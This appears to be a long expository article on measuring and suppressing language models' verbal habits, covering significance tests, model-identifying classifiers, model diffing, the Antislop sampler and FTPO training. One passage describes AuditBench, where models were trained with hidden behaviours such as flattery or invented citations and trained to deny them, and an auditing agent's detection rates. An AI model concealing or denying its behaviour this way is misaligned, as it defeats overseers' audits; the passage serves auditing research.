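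The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the patterns that a check reports. It sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which:

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

Here q is the acceptable share of false alarms. The check then reports the first k patterns. For example, suppose q is 0.05 and five words have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three words pass. Without the correction, the fourth would also have counted as significant.

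This correction accounts only for chance differences. If the human baseline is a poor match, the differences are real but do not show a quirk. In a very large sample, even a word that a model uses 2% more often than people do can pass the test, so a check also needs a minimum ratio of model use to human use.

The test should also compare the number of answers that contain a word, because repeated uses within one story are not independent evidence. The Antislop profiler doesn't test significance. It takes a fixed number of patterns from the top of each list, which suits suppressing the worst quirks but doesn't show how many of the patterns are real.

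### Repetition within a text and across texts

Older measures of repetition are based on how often words or phrases recur within one text. A simple one divides the number of different two-word phrases by the total number of two-word phrases. The score is 1 if no two-word phrase repeats and close to 0 if the text is stuck in a loop.

A phrase that appears once in each of 1,000 stories does not lower any story's score, so a program has to analyse the stories together to find it. In one of Paech and colleagues' tests, a version of Mistral Small produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times across 96 writing prompts.

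Pooling has the opposite weakness, since one story in which the model loops can supply hundreds of uses. Counting the stories as well as the total uses separates habits from loops. A total of 1,000 uses shows a habit if they come from 1,000 stories, but probably a loop if they come from only two.

### How to test for favoured numbers

Numbers need no human baseline, so the tester only has to repeat the request in separate conversations and count the answers.

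A test needs more calls to detect weaker quirks reliably. Suppose a check for numbers from 1 to 100 raises an alarm when any number comes up at least 4 times in 20 calls. A fair generator would trigger it less than once in 200 tests. GPT-4o would trigger it almost every time, since it answered 42 in 78% of Jang and colleagues' calls. GPT-5.4's favourite number, which made up 11% of its answers, would trigger it only about 17% of the time. With 200 calls and a threshold of 10, the false-alarm rate is about the same, but GPT-5.4's favourite would trigger the alarm over 99% of the time.

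When a model's probabilities are available, a tester can calculate the probability of each answer n directly, as Ansari did:

P(n) = Σ over spellings of n [ product of its token probabilities × P(stop) ]

P(stop) is the probability that the answer ends after the number. Without it, the probability of 1 would include answers such as 17, which also start with "1". The sum covers the number with and without a space before it, because models often treat these as different tokens.

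Ansari compared this method with 5,000 sampled answers from Qwen3-0.6B. The favourite number was 15 in both cases, with a calculated probability of 57.9% and 58.7% of the sampled answers. The total variation distance from uniform was 0.708 by calculation and 0.728 in the sample, which includes some sampling noise.

In that test, only about 15% of the model's replies were a plain number in the requested range, so the favourite number is based on a small share of the replies. Any test that discards invalid answers should report how many it discarded.

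A test also needs a control to catch mistakes in its code. Ansari ran 200,000 numbers from a secure random generator through the same analysis, which gave a distance of 0.004, close to the expected zero. Hardware can also affect the results. When two computers ran the same models with different number formats, the favourite was the same in 96.2% of comparisons, so a new favourite does not always mean the developer has changed the model.

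### Telling models apart by their text

A classifier can detect differences between models without a list of patterns to look for. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model, and it correctly identified the model behind 97.1% of the remaining answers.

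To find out which features gave the models away, they altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Version of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed, words shuffled | 88.9% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed, letters shuffled | 39.1% |
| Only the formatting kept | 73.1% |
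| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Guessing | 20% |

Several features help the classifier tell models apart. The shuffled texts have no sentence structure left, so the classifier must be relying on word choice. The translations contain hardly any of the original English words, so there it must be relying on what the models included and how they arranged it. With formatting alone, it still reaches 73.1% accuracy.

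Each classifier was trained on texts altered in the same way as those it was tested on. The results therefore show only that paraphrased answers keep enough evidence for a classifier trained on paraphrases to recognise them. A classifier trained on ordinary answers might not.

Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, found the same pattern in image captions. A classifier picked the right model out of four for 99.5% of captions. In tests with three of the models, accuracy was 99.4% after word shuffling but 34.5% after letter shuffling, about the same as guessing. When they reduced each caption to a list of keywords, accuracy was still 92.9%, so the models differ in which details they mention. Gemini, for instance, often describes the camera angle.

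These differences mostly disappeared when Tao and colleagues used the captions to generate pictures. A classifier that saw only the pictures identified the caption's source at most 50% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. So a quirk that is obvious in a text may have little effect on what another program does with it.

### What a classifier misses

A classifier's high accuracy shows that models differ, but not that any of them overuses a pattern. If every model overused "tapestry" equally, the word would not help a classifier tell them apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier had no human baseline, and some of the differences would be hard for a reader to notice. For example, Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other four models.

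The main classifier's results do not show which features it used, so Sun and colleagues trained a simpler one on counts of single words and word pairs. This classifier was right 85.5% of the time. It associated "certainly" and "such as" with ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" with Claude. A tester could then compare how often these phrases appear in the models' output and in human text.

A classifier can also only name models it was trained on. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Someone using it to identify a model outside the training data would get a confident but wrong answer. Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Accuracy in distinguishing four sizes of Qwen2.5 was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

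Classifiers can also detect habits that one model has copied from another. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma. A classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time, although they started out identical. When the researchers trained base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling those two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

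### Individual judgements and general bias

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, object that a classifier can succeed by recognising a general style, such as frequent use of certain phrases or formatting. To test whether models also judge particular things differently, they asked ten open-weight models to rate about 107,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or moral each word is. They repeated this five times, which gave 74.9 million ratings.

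They divided each rating into five parts:

yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here y is the rating that model j gives word i on attempt k, and μ is the overall average. The term τ is the part of the word's rating that all models share, β is the model's general tendency to rate high or low, ι is the model's individual judgement of that word, and ε is random variation between attempts.

Suppose the average rating for excitement is 5, and the models on average rate "storm" 2 points higher. One model generally rates words 0.5 points higher than the others, and gives "storm" an average of 8. Its individual judgement of "storm" is then 8 − 5 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5.

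Individual judgements accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, and shared judgements for 32.1%. The rest was general bias and random variation. The individual share ranged from 4.8% for ratings of how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for ratings of how masculine or feminine it is. In simulated data without individual judgements, the individual share was always below 0.033%, so chance cannot explain the result. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own ratings on the other scales than from other models' ratings.

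However, the formula treats general bias as a constant shift. A model that uses both ends of a scale more often would rate some words too high and others too low, and the formula would count part of this as individual judgement. The ratings are also single numbers for isolated words, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences affect what models do in longer tasks.

Their criticism of Sun and colleagues is only partly convincing. General style probably explains much of the 97.1%, but frequent use of particular English phrases cannot explain why the classifier still worked on Chinese translations. But a general preference for long, detailed answers could survive translation, so the test does not isolate individual judgements.

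### Finding habits that nobody has named

Counting finds overused wording but may miss a change in tone or subject. Another approach is to show a language model two sets of answers and ask it to describe how they differ. Sun and colleagues did this with 35 pairs of answers from ChatGPT and Claude, and four models gave broadly the same description, that ChatGPT's answers were more detailed and Claude's more concise. The researchers did not test the descriptions on new answers, and a plausible description may not hold beyond the examples it was based on.

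Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, added such a test. Their method compares a model with a modified version of it:

1. Both versions answer the same prompts, which a program has grouped by topic.
2. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one group and describes how the two versions differ.
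3. A second model receives this description and new answers to other prompts in the group, without being told which version wrote them. It scores how well each answer fits the description of one version or the other.
4. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two versions, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of descriptions.

The results include AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer from one version scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the description separates the versions no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

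To try out the method, Pope and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite one of 36 personas through a hidden instruction, then looked for the persona in 35 groups of prompts about other subjects. The description passed the test in nearly every group, with an average AUC of 0.94, but only 65% of the groups produced a description that matched the planted persona. The other descriptions usually gave a related but vaguer trait, so a description can pass the test without identifying the actual quirk.

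The method also found side effects that nobody had planted. Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in a Llama model, one of them about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model began to mention Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in answers about other subjects. A standard test with yes-or-no questions had shown almost no change in the model.

Whether the method finds a side effect depends heavily on the prompts. For a model modified to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions based on questions about personality passed, though about seven would have passed by chance at a 5% false-alarm rate without correction. When the prompts asked for completions of factual text, about 10 of 50 descriptions passed. The modified model's completions were vaguer and less accurate, but the effect was small, with an average AUC of 0.59.

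The descriptions often combine several differences and can pass even if some of them are false. The model that scores the answers also makes mistakes, and rare behaviour may not appear in the sample.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept. They had Llama 3.3 70B read answers from other models, recorded which of about 61,500 labelled features became active, and compared how often each feature appeared in different models' answers. Having language models write the descriptions instead cost two to eight times as much.

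This method showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. It also showed that the post-trained model Tulu 3 had learned to write "I hope it is correct" after mathematics questions in a particular format. A search for overused phrases across all its answers could easily miss this habit, because it depends on the format of the question.

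The method can find only concepts that the autoencoder has a feature for. The company that released the autoencoder had removed many features related to harmful content, so the method could miss a quirk in that area. Feature labels can also be wrong, so Jiang, Sun and colleagues rewrote the most important ones and had a model check each reported difference against the actual answers.

### Comparing successive versions

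Both methods can show what has changed when a developer updates a model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview on 1,000 real user requests. Both the model-written descriptions and the autoencoder showed that the preview used more tables. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The share with formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

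The language model described the preview as using tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method described it as using more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that form a table in plain text. The language model's description is easier to understand, although the characters are easier to count.

To judge a description, Kempf and colleagues measure how often it applies and how often it points to the right version when it does. The net difference between the versions combines the two:

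net difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

One test used a Qwen model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" applied to only 3.4% of the pairs of answers but was right every time, giving a net difference of 3.4 percentage points. A description that applied to every pair but was right only 51.7% of the time would have the same net difference. A report should therefore give both how often a description applies and how often it is right, so that readers can distinguish a rare but clear change from a description that is little better than chance.

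The comparison also cannot find a planted quirk that does not appear in the outputs. Kempf and colleagues tested a Gemma model that another team had trained to assume that the user was female. Neither method found this, because the model never stated the assumption in its answers to these requests. Both methods instead reported that its answers were shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the fine-tuning but not its purpose.

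### Tracking live use

Developers can also count patterns in real conversations, as OpenAI did when it investigated ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin". These conversations cover far more situations than any set of test prompts, and counting words takes so little computation that developers can do it every day. Pope and colleagues' method is better suited to occasional audits, since the computation it needs grows with the number of descriptions and tests.

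False alarms come mainly from changes in what users ask for. Suppose requests about fantasy games rise from 1% to 3% of all conversations. The model mentions goblins in 10% of its answers to these requests and in 0.01% of its other answers. The share of all answers that mention goblins then rises from 0.11% to 0.31%, an increase of 182%, although the model has not changed. OpenAI measured a rise of about the same size, 175%.

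Running a fixed set of prompts on every new version helps show whether the model is responsible for a change, because the requests stay the same. But those prompts may not include the situations where the quirk occurs, so live counts are better for noticing a change in the first place. Usually only the company that runs a service can count patterns in all its conversations, and it can count only the patterns somebody has chosen to track.

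### Tests with planted quirks

Nobody knows for certain what a complete check for natural quirks would find. To measure how much a detection method misses, researchers can train models to have a known quirk and then use the method to search for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models, made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, becoming more excitable as a conversation goes on, or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

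An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. The table shows its success rates with some of the tools, which it had in addition to ordinary chat.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
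| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Second model writes openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Second model helps the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Second model writes plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Even with the best tool, the agent failed in 42% of investigations. Through chat alone, it reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery. Behaviours that appear only in certain situations were harder to find. For example, one group of models gave purely positive feedback, but only to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat, but when a tool made the models write the user's messages, they often invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then usually identified the quirk.

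Some tools made the results worse by producing false leads. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but misread it. For the model that grew more excitable, the summaries directly described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

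The agent's success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing their behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

These rates do not show how often a check would find an ordinary verbal habit. An overused word should be easier to find, because it is not hidden and no developer trains a model to deny using it. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than normal training, where a behaviour develops gradually. The models also kept any quirks Llama already had, and the scoring counted a correct report of one of these as a wrong guess.

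## How can verbal habits be removed?

Developers and users can try to suppress a verbal habit by adding an instruction to the prompt, changing the sampling rule that chooses each token, or retraining the model so that it produces different logits. Anyone can write an instruction, but most sampling rules require some control over the model's probabilities, and retraining requires access to its weights.

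### Claude's "genuinely"

In February 2026, the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included the line "Claude avoids saying 'genuinely', 'honestly', or 'straightforward'." Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a public archive of the standing instructions in its Claude apps, has the same line for Sonnet 4.6. Within weeks, users complained that Opus still used the words all the time. They gave no counts, so the instruction may have reduced the habit without ending it.

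Anthropic's April prompt for Opus 4.7 omitted the line and itself contained the phrase "genuinely unanswerable". Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, presumed that the new model no longer had the habit. By September the line was back, in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, pointed out that Anthropic now also explained that such words "come off as disingenuous".

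Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls the line a "hot fix" and suspects that the habit was hard to train out or that Anthropic noticed it too late. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, describes an earlier case. About a month before Claude Sonnet 4 came out, an OpenAI model had become notorious for flattery. That left Anthropic too little time for new training, so it used the system prompt to tell Sonnet 4 never to start a response by praising the user's question. Such lines tend to disappear once a later model has learned to avoid the habit. OpenAI's Codex instruction about goblins was a similar stopgap.

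A system prompt also works only where the company includes it. Anthropic's prompts apply to its apps but not to its programming interface, so developers who build products on Claude get the model without them. Retraining changes the model's behaviour in both. In the articles that Graphite had the models write without any such instruction, Opus 5.5 used "is genuinely" far less often than Opus 5.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows where the habit came from. Some users blame Claude's constitution, a long document on how Claude should behave that Anthropic uses in training. One user counted 46 uses of "genuine" and "genuinely" in it. If a model scores Claude's answers against the constitution during reinforcement learning, answers with similar wording could earn more reward.

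Other users dispute this. One had noticed the word in Claude Sonnet 4.5, before Anthropic published the constitution, although the company may have trained on earlier drafts. Another thinks Gemini and GPT models overuse the word too. Claude may also have helped write the constitution, in which case its habit could have caused the 46 uses. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to train the same model on two versions of the text, one without these words.

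### Why naming a word can fail to suppress it

An instruction that forbids a word also puts that word in the prompt, which might make the model more likely to use it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The model answered 2,500 prompts 16 times each. Each prompt had one expected answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and an instruction not to use that word.

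The model used the forbidden word in 5% of answers when the word's original probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher. Rana fitted a curve that gives the risk for any original probability P₀:

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

The risk is 5% for a word whose original probability was close to 0, 17% at 0.5 and 45% at 1. Individual prompts varied widely around these figures.

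Rana then compared the word's probability with and without the instruction. For words that started at 0.8 or higher, the instruction lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 when the model complied and only 0.19 when it did not. Part of this gap is automatic, because the model can fail only if the word remains likely. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Naming a word can therefore make it more likely, but most failures occur because the instruction has too little effect.

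Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, focus more on how telling a model to avoid a word can backfire. They gave nine open models the instruction "do not mention X", added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and then measured the probability of X. The forbidden word was often more likely than in their baseline, especially when the added text was about a related subject. But the baseline was the word's probability after the longest added texts, so part of the increase may only reflect how recently the word had appeared. Several of the nine were base models, which do not reliably follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B, a newer post-trained model, showed little or no increase.

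These experiments differ from the case of "genuinely", which is rarely the expected next word but could fit in many places in a long answer. An instruction can make such a word much less likely at each position and still leave it in many answers. Suppose the word has a probability of 0.1% at each of 1,000 positions. The chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If an instruction halves the probability at every position, that chance only falls to 39%.

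Instructions have worked well against one sentence pattern. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) studied sentences that deny one thing to claim something grander, such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Claude models of three sizes wrote 72 Italian texts, half of them with a one-line instruction to write affirmatively and avoid this pattern. The table shows how often the pattern appeared per 10,000 words.

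| Genre | Plain request | With the instruction | Human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | about 14 |
| Argument | 56.9 | 17.2 | about 12 |
| Promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 | no baseline |

The fall in promotional text could easily be chance, but the other two falls are statistically significant. The two larger models stopped using the pattern, while the smallest used it about half as often. Boggia's instruction may have worked better than one line in Claude's long system prompt because it was part of the request and described what to write instead. It worked even though it named the forbidden patterns.

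### Bans and penalties on tokens

A developer can ban a token by subtracting a large number, typically 100, from its logit, so that the model almost never chooses it. But many words consist of several tokens. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a model may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" then also blocks every other word that starts with it. When they banned 8,000 patterns this way in gemma-3-12b, its score for writing quality fell from 68 to 28 out of 100. The text was full of repetition and spelling errors, and parts made no sense.

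Other sampling rules work without a list of patterns.

| Rule | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty | Lowers the logits of tokens that are already in the text | The first use of a word |
| DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") | Makes the model less likely to continue a sequence that already occurred in the text | A phrase that occurs once in each of many texts |
| XTC ("Exclude Top Choices") | Removes the most likely tokens at some steps | An overused word that is not among the most likely |

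A repetition penalty also affects words that have to recur, such as "the". DRY avoids most of this problem by looking for whole sequences.

XTC removes every token above a set probability except the least likely of them. In the earlier example of a model continuing "Time is a", a threshold of 10% would remove "river" and keep "thief", whose probability would rise from 24.5% to 73%. That avoids a cliché, but XTC takes no account of how often people use a word. It would also remove a plain and accurate word if that were the most likely choice.

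### The Antislop sampler

Paech and colleagues designed their sampler to suppress a list of specific patterns without blocking other words. The patterns can be words, phrases or search expressions for constructions such as "it's not X, it's Y". The sampler works in these steps:

1. The model writes as usual while the program checks the text for patterns on the list.
2. When a complete pattern appears, the program goes back to the pattern's first token.
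3. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1.
4. It drops candidates that are much less likely than the best remaining one, a rule known as min-p, and draws again.
5. If the same token comes up again, the program lets the pattern stand, because otherwise it could go back forever.

Since the program waits for the whole pattern, a ban on "catatonic" has no effect on "category".

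Suppose the model has just written "Elara", whose first token had a probability of 0.9. Four other names had probabilities of 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. At a strength of 0.2, the multiplier is 10⁻², so 0.9 becomes 0.009. If min-p keeps every token with at least a tenth of the top candidate's probability, the cut-off is now 0.005, and all five names remain. The five values sum to 0.109, so the chance of drawing "Elara" again is 0.009 / 0.109, about 8.3%.

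At a strength of 1, the multiplier is 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.9 becomes 0.00000000009. Min-p then removes "Elara", and even without min-p it would come up only about once in a billion draws.

A weaker ban lets a word through when nothing else fits. Paech and colleagues describe a request for an essay on tapestry weaving, with "tapestry" on the list of banned words. After "The art of", "tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. A ban of strength 0.2 lowers "tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely, so min-p, which discards words much less likely than the top candidate, removes it and the model writes "tapestry". At a strength of 0.4, the sampler suppressed about 90% of listed patterns in ordinary stories but still allowed a phrase when the prompt asked for it.

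At full strength, the sampler suppressed every item on lists of up to 8,000 patterns, and the writing-quality score rose slightly. It also removed every "it's not X, it's Y" sentence from the output of Qwen3-4B, a model that used many of them.

The method slows the model down, because the program may have to go back hundreds of times in one text. With 1,000 patterns, the model produced 69% fewer tokens per second, so a text took about 3 times as long. With 8,000 patterns, it produced 96% fewer, so a text took about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues consider these worst cases. Few users would need 8,000 patterns, and the tested version checked the text in chunks, so it often wrote tokens it then had to discard.

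Users who have no access to a model's probabilities can select or edit its finished answers. Boggia had a program count the contrasts in six Italian drafts of each text and keep the draft with the fewest. This lowered the rate of contrasts from 59.9 to 20.9 per 10,000 words. When a model rewrote a draft in affirmative sentences, the rate fell to zero. Both methods multiply the amount of text that must be generated, and Boggia tested them on only six prompts.

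### Retraining single tokens

To avoid the loss of speed, Paech and colleagues developed a training method called Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). The sampler supplies the training data. Every time it goes back, the program records the text so far, the rejected token and several acceptable alternatives. One example has these parts:

- Text so far: a request for a story and the words "Once upon a time, Princess"
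- Rejected: "Elara"
- Chosen: "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde"

Training then adjusts the model to reduce a total penalty, or loss, with three parts:

L = L_preference + λ₁ L_target + λ₂ L_other

The factors λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third parts count.

The preference loss makes the chosen names overtake "Elara". For each one, the program computes the gap Δ between its logit and that of "Elara", then a penalty and a weight:

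penalty = ln(1 + exp(m − Δ))

weight = (m − Δ) / m, limited to between 0 and 1

Here m is the lead that a chosen name should reach, 2 by default. The table shows three possible cases.

| Name | Gap Δ | Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nadia" | −1 | 3.05 | 1 |
| "Freya" | 1 | 1.31 | 0.5 |
| "Isolde" | 2.5 | 0.47 | 0 |

"Nadia" is still behind "Elara", so its penalty counts in full. "Isolde" already leads by more than 2, so it no longer affects training. The loss is the weighted average of the penalties, (3.05 × 1 + 1.31 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 2.5.

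The target loss keeps the logits of "Elara" and the chosen names from moving too far from their original values. Changes up to a threshold carry no penalty, and beyond it the penalty grows with the square of the excess. If the threshold is 1, a change of 3 carries a penalty of (3 − 1)² = 4.

The third part applies to all other tokens and penalises any change. Paech and colleagues measure these changes in logits rather than probabilities. Probabilities always add up to 1, so making "Elara" less likely must make other tokens more likely, and a penalty on probability changes would penalise those increases even for unrelated words.

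They tested what happens with different settings.

| Version of gemma-3-12b | Suppression | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 67.8 |
| FTPO, default settings | 84.5% | 67.9 |
| Required lead raised from 2 to 16 | 98.2% | 19.6 |
| No target loss | 94.5% | 39.7 |
| Target loss eight times as strong | 55.9% | 69.7 |

With a required lead of 16, training almost never stops adjusting the model, and the model ended up repeating single words. Suppressing verbal habits further is therefore easy, but it damages the model's other writing.

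### FTPO compared with DPO

The main experiment compared FTPO with DPO on the same examples. DPO raises only one chosen token per example, and it has no cut-off once that token is far enough ahead.

| Method and number of patterns | Suppression | Writing quality | Quality of long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
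| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

Paech and colleagues report that FTPO achieved 83% to 92% suppression and kept quality within 1% of the original, while DPO achieved 80% to 82% suppression and lost 6 to 15 points of quality. The scores in the table imply a slightly smaller loss for DPO, of 5 to 13 points. Token banning did far worse than either, with a score of 28 for 8,000 patterns.

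FTPO had some side effects. With 2,000 patterns, the score for long stories fell by almost 4 points and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59.0% to 55.9%. With 8,000 patterns, neither fell. Suppressing more patterns should not do less damage, so some of these differences are probably chance variation between training runs.

The size of DPO's disadvantage depends on β, the setting that controls how strongly a model is tied to its original probabilities. The main comparison used a β of 0.1. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, a β of 1 reduced DPO's loss of quality to less than 1%. FTPO still performed better, because DPO then suppressed only 74.7% of the patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO.

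The evidence covers three open models from 2024 and 2025. Mistral Small did about as well as gemma-3-12b, with 89.5% suppression and a small gain in quality. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so Paech and colleagues trained only its last layer and reached 66.4% suppression. They tested only creative writing, and no human readers judged the results. GPT-5 scored the short texts and Claude Sonnet 4 the long stories. Such scores can show that a model has started to repeat itself or make spelling mistakes, but a judge model with its own verbal habits may not detect the improvement that people would care about most.

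Boggia also found ordinary DPO disappointing. After training on 570 pairs of Italian texts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct usually ranked the plain version above the one with a contrast, but its own writing had slightly more contrasts than before. Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain texts cut the rate of contrasts from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words, though Boggia checked only informally whether the resulting texts still made sense. Both methods trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model.

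### What removal should aim at

A rate of 1.7 is far below the human rates of about 12 to 14 in these genres, so this adapter replaced overuse with underuse. Claude Opus 5.5, which hardly ever writes an em dash, has the same problem. Boggia argues that removal should aim for the human rate in each genre.

Removing verbal habits requires different changes in different genres. Boggia counted contrasts per 10,000 words in English texts by three sizes of Claude and in human texts.

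| Genre | Human texts | Claude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |

Claude used the pattern too often in speeches and too seldom in informal answers. Only these two differences were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and neither would remain significant after correcting for the seven genres tested. The human speeches were by speakers such as Jefferson and Lincoln, so that comparison mixes differences between people and models with differences between centuries.

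Errors in counting are a bigger problem. In a check of an Italian version of the counting program, 82% of the patterns it found in model text were real corrections, but only 17% of those in human text were, because people mostly used the same words for ordinary contrasts. If the same held for English, the human rate for speeches would be about 2.5 and Claude's about 27, a ratio of 11 instead of 2.2. For informal answers, the human rate would be 1.4 and Claude's 1.1, so the underuse would nearly disappear. These adjusted rates are rough, because the check included only 26 passages of model text and ignored patterns the program missed. But the check shows that the human rate, which is supposed to be the target, is less reliable than Claude's.

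If the target is known, the strength of Boggia's adapter can be set between 0 and 1. The table shows the rate of contrasts in Italian.

| Strength | Speeches | Promotional text | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Human texts | about 14 | no baseline | about 12 |

A strength of 0.75 gives almost exactly the human rate for argument, but speeches would need a strength between 0.25 and 0.5, so no single setting suits both. The rise to 96.0 in promotional text may be noise, since each figure comes from only 12 texts.

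A model could use a construction as often as people do and still use it in the wrong places. "A whale is not a fish but a mammal" corrects a mistake a reader might make. "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation" denies something true, since the product is a course. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of contrasts in research papers on language technology, points out that a useful contrast and a needless one can contain the same words. *Not X, but When* (2026) therefore judges the Mandarin version of the pattern by whether it suits its context. Word lists and sampling rules based on them cannot make this distinction, but retraining examples can reflect it if the people or models that select them keep the useful contrasts.

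### Replacement by near variants

A model that can no longer use a pattern may replace it with something nearly the same. Paech and colleagues cite a study by Jon and others, who found that machine translation models replaced banned words with slightly different spellings or closely related forms. The same can happen with a whole style. Anthropic had told Claude in its system prompt to avoid bullet points, and Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 wrote bulleted lists without the bullets, packing curt points into dense paragraphs. Anthropic relaxed the rule for Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5's switch to "it's more than X, it's Y" may be a similar case, although nobody outside Anthropic knows whether a deliberate fix caused it.

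A model that is stopped from calling its heroine Elara could settle on another name, just as GPT-4o mostly switched to 37 when it could not answer 42. FTPO reduces this risk by raising the probability of several alternatives at once. After FTPO training, the variety of gemma-3-12b's vocabulary stayed between 95% and 101% of the original, so the model probably did not replace the banned patterns by overusing a few new ones.

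The suppression rate cannot settle this, because it counts only patterns on the list. If a model replaced every "voice barely above a whisper" with "voice little more than a whisper", the method would score 100% and readers would notice no improvement. A tester therefore has to profile the new output from scratch and look for patterns that have become more common. Paech and colleagues' program can do this automatically. It runs at least two rounds, because banning the first list can lead the model to overuse new patterns, which developers can then add to the list.

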